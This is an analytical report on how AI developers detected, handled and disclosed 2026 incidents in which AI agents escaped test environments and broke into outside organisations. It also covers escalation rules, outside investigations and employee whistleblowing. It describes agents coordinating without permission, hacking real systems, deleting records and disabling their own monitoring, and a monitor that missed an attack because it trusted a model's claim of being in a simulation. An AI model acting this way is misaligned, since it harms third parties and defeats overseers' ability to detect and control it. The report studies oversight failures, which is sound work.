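- Severity triggers will define which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate and what response each level requires. OpenAI's examples are attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting past another company's security controls.
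- An escalation protocol will cover problems that employees notice as well as those that monitors flag.
- The plan will specify which teams must take part in a response, including security and safety staff.
- OpenAI will clarify decision rights for pausing an activity, isolating systems, ordering containment, notifying affected parties and approving a restart.

These are the right subjects. The May observation and the June alert would both have met at least one of the example triggers, because the agents were coordinating without permission. The clause on employees matters most for May, when people noticed the problem themselves.

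The third part is weaker. A responder can use a list of teams to see whom to invite, but handling the June alert required one person with the duty to decide. OpenAI could still fix this in the decision rights by assigning each decision to a job title and naming a deputy for nights and weekends.

OpenAI put all four under the heading "Changes made", although the text below it is mostly in the future tense and the framework for severity triggers was still in development.

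The 30-minute rule was further along, and the June alert is a useful test of it. Responders established that day that the alert was genuine, so the rule seems to require a pause. But it applies only to the most severe alerts, and someone would first have had to classify a network scan as one. The rule also lets a team continue if it can show that the alert is a "false positive". A responder could reach that conclusion just because ExploitGym asks models to hack, and the on-call staff may have reasoned that way in June. OpenAI should make clear that expected misbehaviour is not a false positive when it crosses the boundary of the test.

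Two technical changes would make the rule easier to follow. OpenAI is building tools to find and stop tests across the company by type of task, agent or workload. It is also working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if the people it pages do not respond, which would be particularly useful at night.

### What has changed since August

The first serious test came within a month. In late September, according to The New York Times, OpenAI revealed that its new safeguards had failed to stop its latest model from reaching the internet. A review of older activity then found other unauthorised access that nobody had detected.

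OpenAI's later decisions were very different from those of the early summer. It paused training of its most advanced models and began an extensive review of unexpected behaviour. On September 28 it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model, because of security concerns its researchers had raised. Months earlier, if the Times is right, executives had responded to similar concerns by pointing to the release date. By September state investigators and the world's press were also watching the company, so it is hard to tell how much of the change comes from new procedures and how much from the attention.

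OpenAI's September process for reporting misalignment would have given the May team somewhere to send its observation. But OpenAI designed that process to decide what to investigate and publish, so it can't replace a rule for emergencies.

A smaller episode suggests that reports can still get stuck. In September Patrick Wardle, a software analyst at the Objective-See Foundation, which studies security and privacy risks, reported a serious flaw in ChatGPT through OpenAI's official programme for outside researchers. He told the Times that the report stalled until he wrote directly to Stuckey and to friends at the company, who were all responsive. OpenAI fixed the flaw. Staff use a different channel, but a warning can easily get lost if it reaches the right engineer only through the sender's personal contacts.

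OpenAI also said in August that it was separately reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents in training and testing, including the practices that shaped its response before the breach. That review is the most likely to explain the decisions made in May and June. The company gave no completion date and did not promise to publish the findings. Its internal Safety Advisory Group and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversee the fixes, so someone above the response teams should at least see the findings.

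### What the outside reviewers could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the same day as OpenAI's report. They worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI had planned for two days, but let them return twice when the first data proved insufficient.

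Sources differ on the period covered. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives July 7 to 13, as does Greenblatt's summary for Redwood. The full report gives June 26 to July 13 as the dates OpenAI set. According to Greenblatt's summary, virtually all the data came from the shorter period, which explains most of the discrepancy.

The June 27 alert falls within the longer of the two periods given for the review, while the May observation falls outside both. The alert's inclusion matters less than it seems, because the agreement with OpenAI limited the reviewers to the behaviour, reasoning and collaboration of the agents. They could not assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well the company had investigated or whether its repairs were adequate. They also did not see OpenAI's technical report before it came out, and checking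 its claims was not part of their job.

METR and Redwood's work is therefore good evidence about the agents, but it offers none about the staff. Neither organization examined why nothing came of the May team's observation, why the on-call staff let the June test continue, or who approved the July restart. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate "key findings", but it hasn't said whether those findings covered these decisions, and CrowdStrike was assisting the company's outside lawyers.

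Even within their limits, the reviewers depended on OpenAI. They took no payment, though METR (2026) disclosed that they had used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except in cases marked in the text. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could still redact the text or refuse access next time. That goes too far, since OpenAI allowed the release of findings that embarrassed it. But the commenter also made a good proposal, which was to give investigators access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Its investigators examine what the crew and controllers did as well as how the aircraft performed.

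METR wants a fuller investigation than it got. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it has called for inquiries that trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs and check whether the developer's countermeasures would fix the cause. It accepts that these could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early investigations to give the public basic facts sooner.

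### What is missing from the public record

Forlini's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported on July 24, soon after the breach, that OpenAI was already under pressure to give a fuller account. Hugging Face published its own technical account on July 29, with code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's account came four weeks later and included neither. It also left out the instructions researchers had given the agents and the real messages OpenAI staff had shown at Black Hat.

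Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, identified a more important gap in OpenAI's report, which includes essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models and none from the company's employees.

Publishing the agents' logs would solve only part of that problem. Other researchers could check how the agents behaved, and perhaps find things that three people missed in six days, but they could not learn from the logs what the on-call staff were thinking on June 27. For that, outsiders would need the notes from the alert, any messages between the research and security teams in late May, and the record of who agreed to restart the tests on July 7.

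OpenAI could release much of this without naming anyone. A blameless review can identify people by job title and describe what the on-call responder saw and believed, whom they consulted, and their advice to continue the test. Other developers would learn more about escalation from that description than from another page on server security. It would also help anyone suing OpenAI, which gives the company's lawyers a strong reason to keep it private. State attorneys general have already asked OpenAI to preserve its evidence, and they may read it long before other AI developers do.

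## How long AI companies took to disclose the incidents of 2026

OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It told Hugging Face the day it found out and the public a day later. A disclosure lag is the time between an event and a company's notice to the affected party or the public. It includes both the time the company takes to discover what happened and the time it then takes to notify them.

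All the other 2026 break-ins with known dates took months to become public. The table lists, in order of publication, ten cases in which AI models entered or used outside systems without permission.

| Company and case | Event | Company found it | Company told the affected party | Publication | What prompted publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20 | July 21 | Victim's own notice of July 16 |
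| Anthropic: three organisations | April onwards | July 23–24 | July 27 (one still not reached by July 30) | July 30 | Own review, after OpenAI's disclosure |
| OpenAI: unnamed website | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | August 4 | Unknown |
| UK AI Security Institute: test of Anthropic's Mythos 5 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | August 4 | Unknown |
| Meta: unnamed service | Unknown | Late July | Unknown | August 5 | Press report |
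| OpenAI: German wiki | From May 24 | Unknown | Unknown | September 5 | Outside researchers' report |
| Anthropic: fourth incident | January | August | Unknown | September | Own review |
| Google: three companies | May | Late July | Unknown | September 18 | Press questions |
| OpenAI: RubyGems | May | Unknown | Unknown | By late September | Unknown |
| OpenAI: Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June | Unknown | September | By early October | Unknown |

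The public record suggests what prompted disclosure in six of the ten cases. Anthropic's two disclosures came from the company's own reviews, while the other four followed a notice from the victim, journalists' work or outside researchers' findings. The order of events doesn't prove the cause. Meta, for example, may have been about to publish when a journalist reported the incident first.

For some incidents, sources give little information about timing beyond the date of publication. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that on August 4 OpenAI disclosed the break-in at the unnamed website. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* dates the RubyGems attack to May. Neither article gives the date OpenAI found out.

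### Anthropic's search of its own tests

After OpenAI (2026) announced the Hugging Face breach on July 21, Anthropic decided to check its own hacking tests. On July 23, staff began searching the transcripts (records of what a model writes and does during a test) for signs that Claude had reached the internet from an environment meant to be sealed. They stopped all hacking tests the same day. By July 24 they had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

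The earliest incident dated to April. Three models had each broken into a real organisation during an exercise about a fictional one. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data, recognised that the company was real, and carried on. Mythos 5 put harmful software online that ran on 15 outside systems and gave the model a way into a security company. An unreleased research model got into a third organisation and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

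Anthropic contacted the three organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. By then it had managed to reach only two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The oldest of these incidents went undiscovered for roughly 12 to 16 weeks. Anthropic then took three days to contact the victims and six to tell the public. Three days is quick compared with most of the other cases, but they included a weekend, and the models had taken credentials that their owners didn't know were exposed. Anthropic could have phoned the victims on the Friday and told them what it knew so far.

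The longer delay drew criticism in Congress. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office wrote that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, largely concedes the point. The company had spent the spring strengthening its defences but had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had generally run automated checks only after the tests were over, and only on a sample of transcripts.

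By then Anthropic had paused outside partners' hacking tests of unreleased models and, more briefly, its own. It had also built a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers who work with unreleased models under reduced safeguards now have to commit to a set of practices. They should verify before every test that the environment is sealed, confirm that the exercise has a solution, tell the model which systems are off limits, and monitor it throughout.

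Testers who follow these practices could discover a break-in within minutes. But the published version ends with alerting a person and stopping the exercise, and doesn't cover who contacts the victim or how soon.

Monitoring also depends on people taking its warnings seriously. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

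### A fourth incident and a corrected account

In July, Anthropic used AI agents to search the transcripts, but they missed a batch in which the models also had internet access. Staff found that batch in August while assembling records for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. Anthropic disclosed the incident in September and said it had notified all affected parties.

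The August 31 post mentions only the first three incidents and the British institute's case. Anthropic gives only the month it found the missing batch, so outsiders can't tell whether it already knew about the January incident when it published that post.

Anthropic then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The wider search is much better evidence than the July search, although Anthropic relied on its own model for the review and did not list less severe incidents.

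Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. It admitted that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the models said they believed.

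The central facts in Anthropic's July post held up. Three models had entered three organisations' systems, and the victims could act on that without knowing why it had happened. Anthropic's mistake was to add a reassuring explanation after a week's work instead of leaving the cause open. A company that wants to delay might cite this mistake as a reason to finish investigating before it publishes, but Anthropic could have avoided it without delaying the post.

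The July post does not mention that Opus 4.7 deleted records at the company it attacked, but the September account does. The company needed to know this immediately, and Anthropic may have told it privately.

### The testing company they shared

The tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents came from Irregular, a Tel Aviv company founded in 2023 that runs simulations to measure how well AI models can hack. OpenAI, Meta and Google used Irregular too, and each had a model reach the internet by mistake during one of its tests. (OpenAI's case was the break-in at the unnamed website, which was separate from the Hugging Face breach.)

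News of the fault seems to have passed from one company to the next. Anthropic wrote that neither it nor Irregular had known about the open connection until Anthropic's own review, and it notified Irregular of the incidents on July 27. Irregular's spokesperson said in The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms* that all the relevant developers had received notice in late July. OpenAI's July 21 announcement probably led to Google and Meta learning, within about ten days, of break-ins that neither had noticed.

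Meta spoke publicly on August 5, between five days and two weeks after that notice. The Information had reported the incident earlier the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said that "a misconfiguration by Irregular" had given a Meta model internet access, and that the model then exploited a flaw in another company's service. Griffin and Metz's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* identifies the model as the recently released Muse Spark 1.1.

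Meta promised a full retrospective once it had all the facts. Its statement did not say when the break-in happened or name the victim. Stone began by blaming the contractor, whereas Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible.

The companies' statements do not make clear who was supposed to tell the victims. Anthropic contacted them itself, and Google says it informed the three companies that Gemini entered. Meta's statement does not mention contacting the service its model breached. Irregular said the affected organisations had been contacted "as part of the investigation", but did not say by whom.

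When a developer and a contractor run a test together, each may expect the other to report an incident. The developer should have to report it, because it controls the model and can read the record of what the model took. The contractor should have to warn all its other clients on the day it learns of a fault in a shared environment. A short contract clause could set out both duties.

### Google's reasons for not publishing

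Google knew about its incident for at least seven weeks before the public did. In May, Gemini broke into three companies during tests in which a fictional target shared its name with a real business. Google confirmed this on September 18, after a report in The Wall Street Journal, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Until then, Google had been one of the few AI developers with no disclosed security lapse, Sabin (2026) noted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*.

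Google said the event did not warrant disclosure because Gemini had caused no damage and had stopped each time it detected that it was inside a real company's systems. It likened the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company rewards outsiders for finding flaws in its systems. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said: "In this case, the model acted appropriately."

Stopping is better than carrying on, and Google informed the three companies and federal authorities, though it has not said when. The comparison with a bug bounty is weak because Gemini entered these systems by accident, without the invitation and limits that a company sets when it offers a bounty. Google was also judging the harm done by its own model.

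Anthropic had a very similar case with its unreleased research model, which also stopped when it recognised that its target was real. Anthropic published that case six days after finding it, along with two worse ones. From July 30, Google could see that a competitor thought such an event was worth disclosing.

Google's decision may not have harmed the victims, since they could act on a private notice, but it deprived the public and its representatives of information. When California legislators held their hearing on August 10, the public record showed containment failures at three large developers and none at Google.

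### Slow to find out, or slow to tell

Anthropic took at least six months to find its January incident, then less than two months to publish it. Google's break-ins went unnoticed for seven weeks to three months, and Google then withheld them from the public for about the same length of time.

Companies were slow to discover the incidents because they trusted that their tests were sealed and read few of the transcripts. They also could not rely on victims to alert them. Hugging Face caught its intruders, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed anything.

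If Anthropic or Irregular had noticed the open connection in January, they could probably have closed it before the later incidents, which were Claude's break-ins in April and Gemini's in May.

Better monitoring would shorten this part of the lag, but a monitor that reads a model's reasoning isn't enough. When Anthropic tested one new set of monitors on its old incidents, they missed Mythos 5's attack. The model's reasoning had asserted that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this as true. An alarm triggered by any connection to an outside address would not depend on the model's description of its surroundings.

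Once a company knows about an incident, any further delay comes from its decisions about disclosure. Google's managers decided that their incident wasn't harmful enough to publish. OpenAI gave a different reason for not disclosing that its agents had taken over a German software developers' wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes roughly 17,000 posts, beginning on May 24. OpenAI's network addresses appeared on the site on June 21, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that someone at the company knew by then. OpenAI acknowledged the episode on September 5, the day after outside researchers published their findings.

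In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had considered the wiki case "similar to the ones we'd shared". That similarity is not a good reason to leave the person who runs the wiki unnotified, because they would not learn about their own case from a report about another site. The argument would be fair in a research paper, where one example can stand for many.

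Legal deadlines can shorten the time a developer takes to report an incident after discovering it, but they do little to speed up discovery, because they start only once the developer knows of the incident. Under a 48-hour limit like the one California's agencies have proposed, Google would have had to report by early August, if its incident qualified. Anthropic's January incident would still have remained unknown until August.

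A short deadline might discourage companies from searching their logs, since a company that doesn't search is less likely to find incidents it must report. Lawmakers who shorten deadlines should therefore also require developers to look for incidents, as OpenAI's proposed amendment to SB 53 would.

### OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations

By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). Its search for such activity covers about 50 petabytes of records, uses roughly 7,000 processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. AI systems pick out possible cases, and human investigators then examine the evidence.

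OpenAI also notifies an organisation when it can't establish whether the information an agent reached was meant to be public, so a notice does not mean that an agent broke in. This is sensible, since the recipient knows better than OpenAI what it intended to publish. Zahn, in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, counts four Australian government bodies among the recipients, but TechSpot reports confirmed unauthorised access in Australia only at the Medicare portal.

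The agents visited that portal in June, and the authorities heard about it in September. Without knowing when OpenAI discovered the visit, outsiders can't tell whether it spent those months searching or deciding what to say. The same is true of most of the 100 notices. OpenAI expects to send more and has said that the review will take months, according to CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. So far it has found nothing more severe than the Hugging Face breach.

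OpenAI has disclosed recent incidents inside its own systems more quickly. On October 20 it published two cases in which agents had weakened its internal monitoring. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI dated the first to October 3 and said it had discovered the second on October 6. Neither affected anyone outside the company, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026).

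### Incidents that nobody has disclosed

The number of incidents is a poor basis for ranking the companies, because a longer list may reflect more candour as well as more accidents. OpenAI has half the incidents in the table, but it is also paying for an enormous search for incidents. Google's only entry began with a call from its testing partner. The table has no entries from xAI or any Chinese developer, which could mean that their models did nothing they weren't allowed to do or that nobody has checked.

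The companies also count different things. Anthropic reported four incidents and left out less severe ones, while OpenAI counted organisations and included doubtful cases.

Outsiders have already found activity that the companies had not disclosed. Fortune (2026) reported in September that researchers had traced OpenAI's agents to further sites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher and a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University. The researchers could do this because the agents had left traces on public pages. They could not have found a break-in at a private server this way.

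The table probably makes discovery look faster than it is, because it includes only incidents that somebody has already found. The 2026 incidents that take longest to find are not in it yet. For example, a break-in from August that took as long to find as Anthropic's January incident would be discovered around March 2027.

Nearly all the dates of discovery come from the companies themselves. METR may be able to check some of Anthropic's, because its agreement with Anthropic is broader than the one it had with OpenAI. The Anthropic agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may also share confidential information with METR, so METR's investigators could ask them when they first knew of the incidents.

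## What employees report and what they are free to say

Employees could check the dates that AI companies give for incidents and say whether a warning reached anyone with the power to act on it. Few speak publicly, and most of those who do have left their companies. The agreements they signed partly determine what they can say.

### Exit agreements and an undisclosed intrusion

In 2024, there was a public dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements. The Future of Life Institute records objections to non-disparagement clauses and to clauses that let OpenAI take back equity that staff had earned as part of their pay. These clauses gave departing researchers a financial reason to keep any doubts about safety private.

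That June, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn". They wanted protection from retaliation and complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

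In July 2024, the New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of its technology from a staff discussion forum. Executives told employees and the board in April 2023, but did not tell the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken nothing belonging to customers or partners and appeared to be a private individual. Those are fair reasons for not alarming customers, but they don't explain why the company shouldn't tell the authorities that someone had stolen information about advanced AI.

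Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety at OpenAI, sent the board a memo after the intrusion arguing that the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. He said the company had accused him of leaking other information, and he called the dismissal political. OpenAI said his security concerns had not led to his dismissal.

William Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI in February 2024, gave the Senate a similar account of its security that September. He testified that, for long periods, weaknesses would have let employees bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4, according to TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy*. The testimony is useful because it describes something specific that he was in a position to see. He expected OpenAI to reply that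 it was improving, but doubted it would be ready in time.

The agreements have since become less restrictive. In July 2024, Anthropic publicly gave up non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it no longer has such clauses, except where it and an employee have agreed not to criticise each other. Its confidentiality clauses can still restrict what staff say publicly, though they allow reports within the company and to regulators.

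A former OpenAI researcher can now usually call the company reckless, but may not be free to describe the incident that convinced her. This makes public testimony vaguer and harder for a company to rebut.

### The decision before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, and OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal. Management decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account.

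In February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then contacted the police and confirmed that it had considered doing so the previous year. AP's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* reports that OpenAI would refer a user to police only if there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that it had found no credible or imminent planning in Van Rootselaar's case.

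OpenAI changed its criteria for referring accounts. In a letter to Canada's minister for AI, its vice president of global policy wrote that the criteria now cover dangerous users who never mention a target, a weapon or a time (O'Leary, 2026). Experts in mental health and behaviour help assess difficult cases. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025. She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return, because the killer had opened a second account that OpenAI discovered only after the police released the killer's name.

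OpenAI made these promises after Canadian ministers warned that week that they would legislate if the company did not act quickly, according to Reuters' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026). O'Leary wrote that work on the criteria had begun "several months ago", before the shooting became an issue for the company. Global News asked exactly when the changes took effect. It had asked similar questions the day before and received no answer.

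The date matters because a company that lowers its threshold can review cases it recently rejected. If the new criteria were in force before February, a review of banned accounts might have turned up this account again. O'Leary doesn't mention such a review and says only what OpenAI would do if it discovered the account today.

OpenAI had a serious reason to set a high threshold for referring accounts to the police. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, some of them to write violent fiction, and sending the police to an innocent person's home can do real harm. It is also unclear how many of the dozen employees wanted to call the police. But OpenAI would now refer the same account, which in effect concedes that its old threshold was too high.

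In this case a monitor worked, staff discussed the danger and management made a decision. In the Hugging Face breach, by contrast, no one who could act ever saw all the information together. Better escalation would therefore have changed little here. The questions are who had the authority to decide and whether anyone could appeal the decision.

### Who overruled whom

NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) describes thirty lawsuits filed on September 2, whose allegations OpenAI denies. According to the lawsuits, OpenAI's investigators concluded that a user posed a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The lawsuits allege that the global affairs team, led by Chris Lehane and responsible for public relations, overruled the investigators with the approval of Sam Altman, the chief executive.

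In one of the complaints, the plaintiff makes the claim about Lehane and Altman "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that the plaintiff believes it but does not claim to know it first-hand. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had taken part in the decision. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that political or public relations factors played no role.

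Kwon's denial is specific, and he would know who reports to him. But the statement NPR quotes doesn't address whether the investigators recommended a referral, which matters more than whose department rejected it. Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* reports that the province makes the same claim in its own suit, arguing that OpenAI could have prevented the shooting by following its reviewers' advice. Altman has apologised for not alerting the authorities.

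A trial could reveal the internal messages and settle the point. Families filed the first seven suits in April. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss them, arguing that British Columbia is a better place to hear the cases.

Tim Marple, who worked on the investigations team in 2024, told NPR that nobody checks the companies' safety systems except those who profit from the technology. He left before the June 2025 decision, so he can describe the team but not this case. He now helps run a non-profit that works on AI risks. His point about incentives still holds. When investigators and managers disagree about a threat to life, the company could at least require the manager to record the reason and let the investigators seek a second opinion from someone with no commercial role.

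### A letter that executives signed too

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,224 by the next day (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

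The number of signatories is large, and most people who sign such a letter still have careers and equity in the industry. Worry about the pace of development is therefore not limited to people who have quit.

The 2026 letter is weak evidence about dissent because signing it took little courage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was among the signatories, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. Altman had reached a similar view. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him saying that the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development". Unlike the 2024 signatories, who wanted protection from their employers, those of 2026 were mostly agreeing with theirs. An engineer could sign the 2026 letter and still be afraid to tell her manager that a test should stop.

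The number of signatories also doesn't measure the share of staff who agree. The signatories chose themselves, they work at companies of very different sizes, and nobody knows how many colleagues read the letter and decided not to sign.

### Resignations and the New York hearing

On October 5, former employees of AI companies spoke to the New York City Council. The best known was Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September and explained why in posts that drew worldwide attention. According to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), he told the council that AI companies "run on a startup mindset", which suits a photo-sharing app but not a technology this powerful. He thought it more likely than not that people would lose control of AI, which could lead to human extinction.

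Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, also criticised the culture of haste and asked for more transparency. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, warned that the industry was building "our own adversary".

Much of what employees report is forecasting. A resignation shows that a forecast is sincere but doesn't make it more accurate. Former employees' remarks about culture draw more on first-hand knowledge, but the most widely quoted ones concern the industry's general attitude. A single dated example of a warning, with the recipient's job title and response, would be more informative. Confidentiality clauses may partly explain why such examples are rare.

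Senior staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath at the same hearing. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, said the first three agreed to come only after the council threatened them with subpoenas, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026). Elon Musk's SpaceXAI did not attend despite a subpoena. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, declined to estimate the chance of a catastrophe but said that even 1% would be unacceptable. The companies stressed their commitment to safety. This doesn't contradict the former employees, since a firm can be sincerely committed to safety and still move too fast.

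The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* describes an exchange about the firings. Dwyer said she had not been involved and didn't know whether that was why they were fired, but that OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation for reporting safety concerns.

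Whether those policies applied depends on whom the researchers told. According to its answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI protects reports to regulators, but its confidentiality clauses may forbid the same disclosure to a reporter or a competitor. Any company may reasonably dismiss someone who gives secrets to a competitor, but colleagues who hear only that people lost their jobs after talking about rogue agents may conclude that they could be fired for discussing the subject with anyone. OpenAI could make that conclusion less likely by telling staff, without naming anyone, which kind of disclosure broke the rules.

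Other dismissals are just as hard to interpret from outside. The Future of Life Institute lists the case of an executive OpenAI fired in January 2026, citing sexual discrimination, after she opposed a planned erotica feature. The timing doesn't establish that her opposition was the reason. The institute also lists a Google sales employee in London who said the company had punished her for reporting a manager. A judge dismissed all three of her claims. Neither case was about an AI incident, but they are a reminder that an allegation of retaliation can be wrong and that a company's stated reason also needs checking.

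People who resign are probably more worried or more frustrated than the colleagues they leave behind, and some go on to work in advocacy. People who stay have money, friendships and unfinished work at stake. These biases are opposite, but there is no reason to think they cancel out, so it is better to judge each account by the evidence behind it. OpenAI confirmed that it had considered calling the Canadian police, and journalists at The New York Times saw the emails in which two employees warned executives about monitoring. That confirmation and those emails deserve more weight than general statements about culture from either group.

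### The survey nobody has published

An anonymous survey could reach the large majority of staff who neither resign nor talk to the press. The Future of Life Institute would regard it as good practice for a company to have at least one such survey in which 70% or more of staff agree that "I can raise safety concerns without fear". It cites no such survey from any of the nine companies it grades.

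A company that surveys its staff on whether they feel safe speaking up should publish the response rate along with the overall result. If 40% of staff replied and 70% of those said they felt safe, that would be only 28% of the workforce, and frightened employees might be the least likely to reply. The company should also publish separate results for the teams that run and monitor dangerous tests, because positive answers from a large sales staff could hide a problem among a few dozen researchers. An outside body should hold the answers so that nobody fears a manager will recognise theirs.

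Surveys would also be more useful if they asked about events rather than feelings. They could ask whether, in the past year, the employee saw something that should have stopped a test, whether they told anyone, and whether they heard back.

### Where a report goes inside the company

Employees who want to report a problem have several formal routes. The table draws on the Future of Life Institute's review of the companies' policies and their answers to its survey. "None found" means that the institute gave no credit for the feature, though it may still exist in a private company document.

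| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes, for breaches of its scaling policy | Yes | No, only Google's code of conduct | No, only a summary |
| Reporting line run by an outside firm | Yes | Yes | None found | Yes |
| Investigators can write back to an anonymous reporter | Yes | None found | None found | None found |
| Separate route for complaints about top executives | None found | Yes | Yes | None found |
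| Receipt confirmed within seven days | None found | Yes | None found | None found |
| Overall quality, out of 10 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 |

The overall scores are close, but the gaps are in different places. Anthropic lets staff report anonymously and answer follow-up questions without giving their names, so an investigator can still ask which test an employee saw. Employees can also ask informally whether something counts as a breach before accusing anyone. The institute gave the current policy no credit for a separate route for complaints about senior executives, although an earlier version sent complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to the board. Anthropic keeps a second, broader whistleblowing policy internal.

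OpenAI's staff can report concerns to a board member or committee, the compliance officer, lawyers, human resources, an outside provider or a public authority. The company says its investigators can look into senior management and hire outside experts without asking permission. It promises an update within 30 days but sets no deadline for an outcome. In its survey answers, it left former employees off the list of people it protects from retaliation. It also did not select misleading statements about AI capabilities as a concern its policy explicitly covers. Both omissions could discourage a former employee who believes the company misinformed a regulator from reporting it.

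Meta is developing a separate procedure for reporting AI risks. Employees will be able to report confidentially or anonymously, and all reports will go to an internal governance group, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. These people should understand the subject, but the chief AI officer is also likely to be responsible for the work an employee is complaining about, so the procedure needs a way to keep such reports from him.

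None of the four got any credit for publishing measures of whether its system works, such as how many reports it receives, how they end and how often retaliation follows. Employees can find out where to send a report, but not what happened to people who sent one before. None of the four promised to check for retaliation in the year after an investigation.

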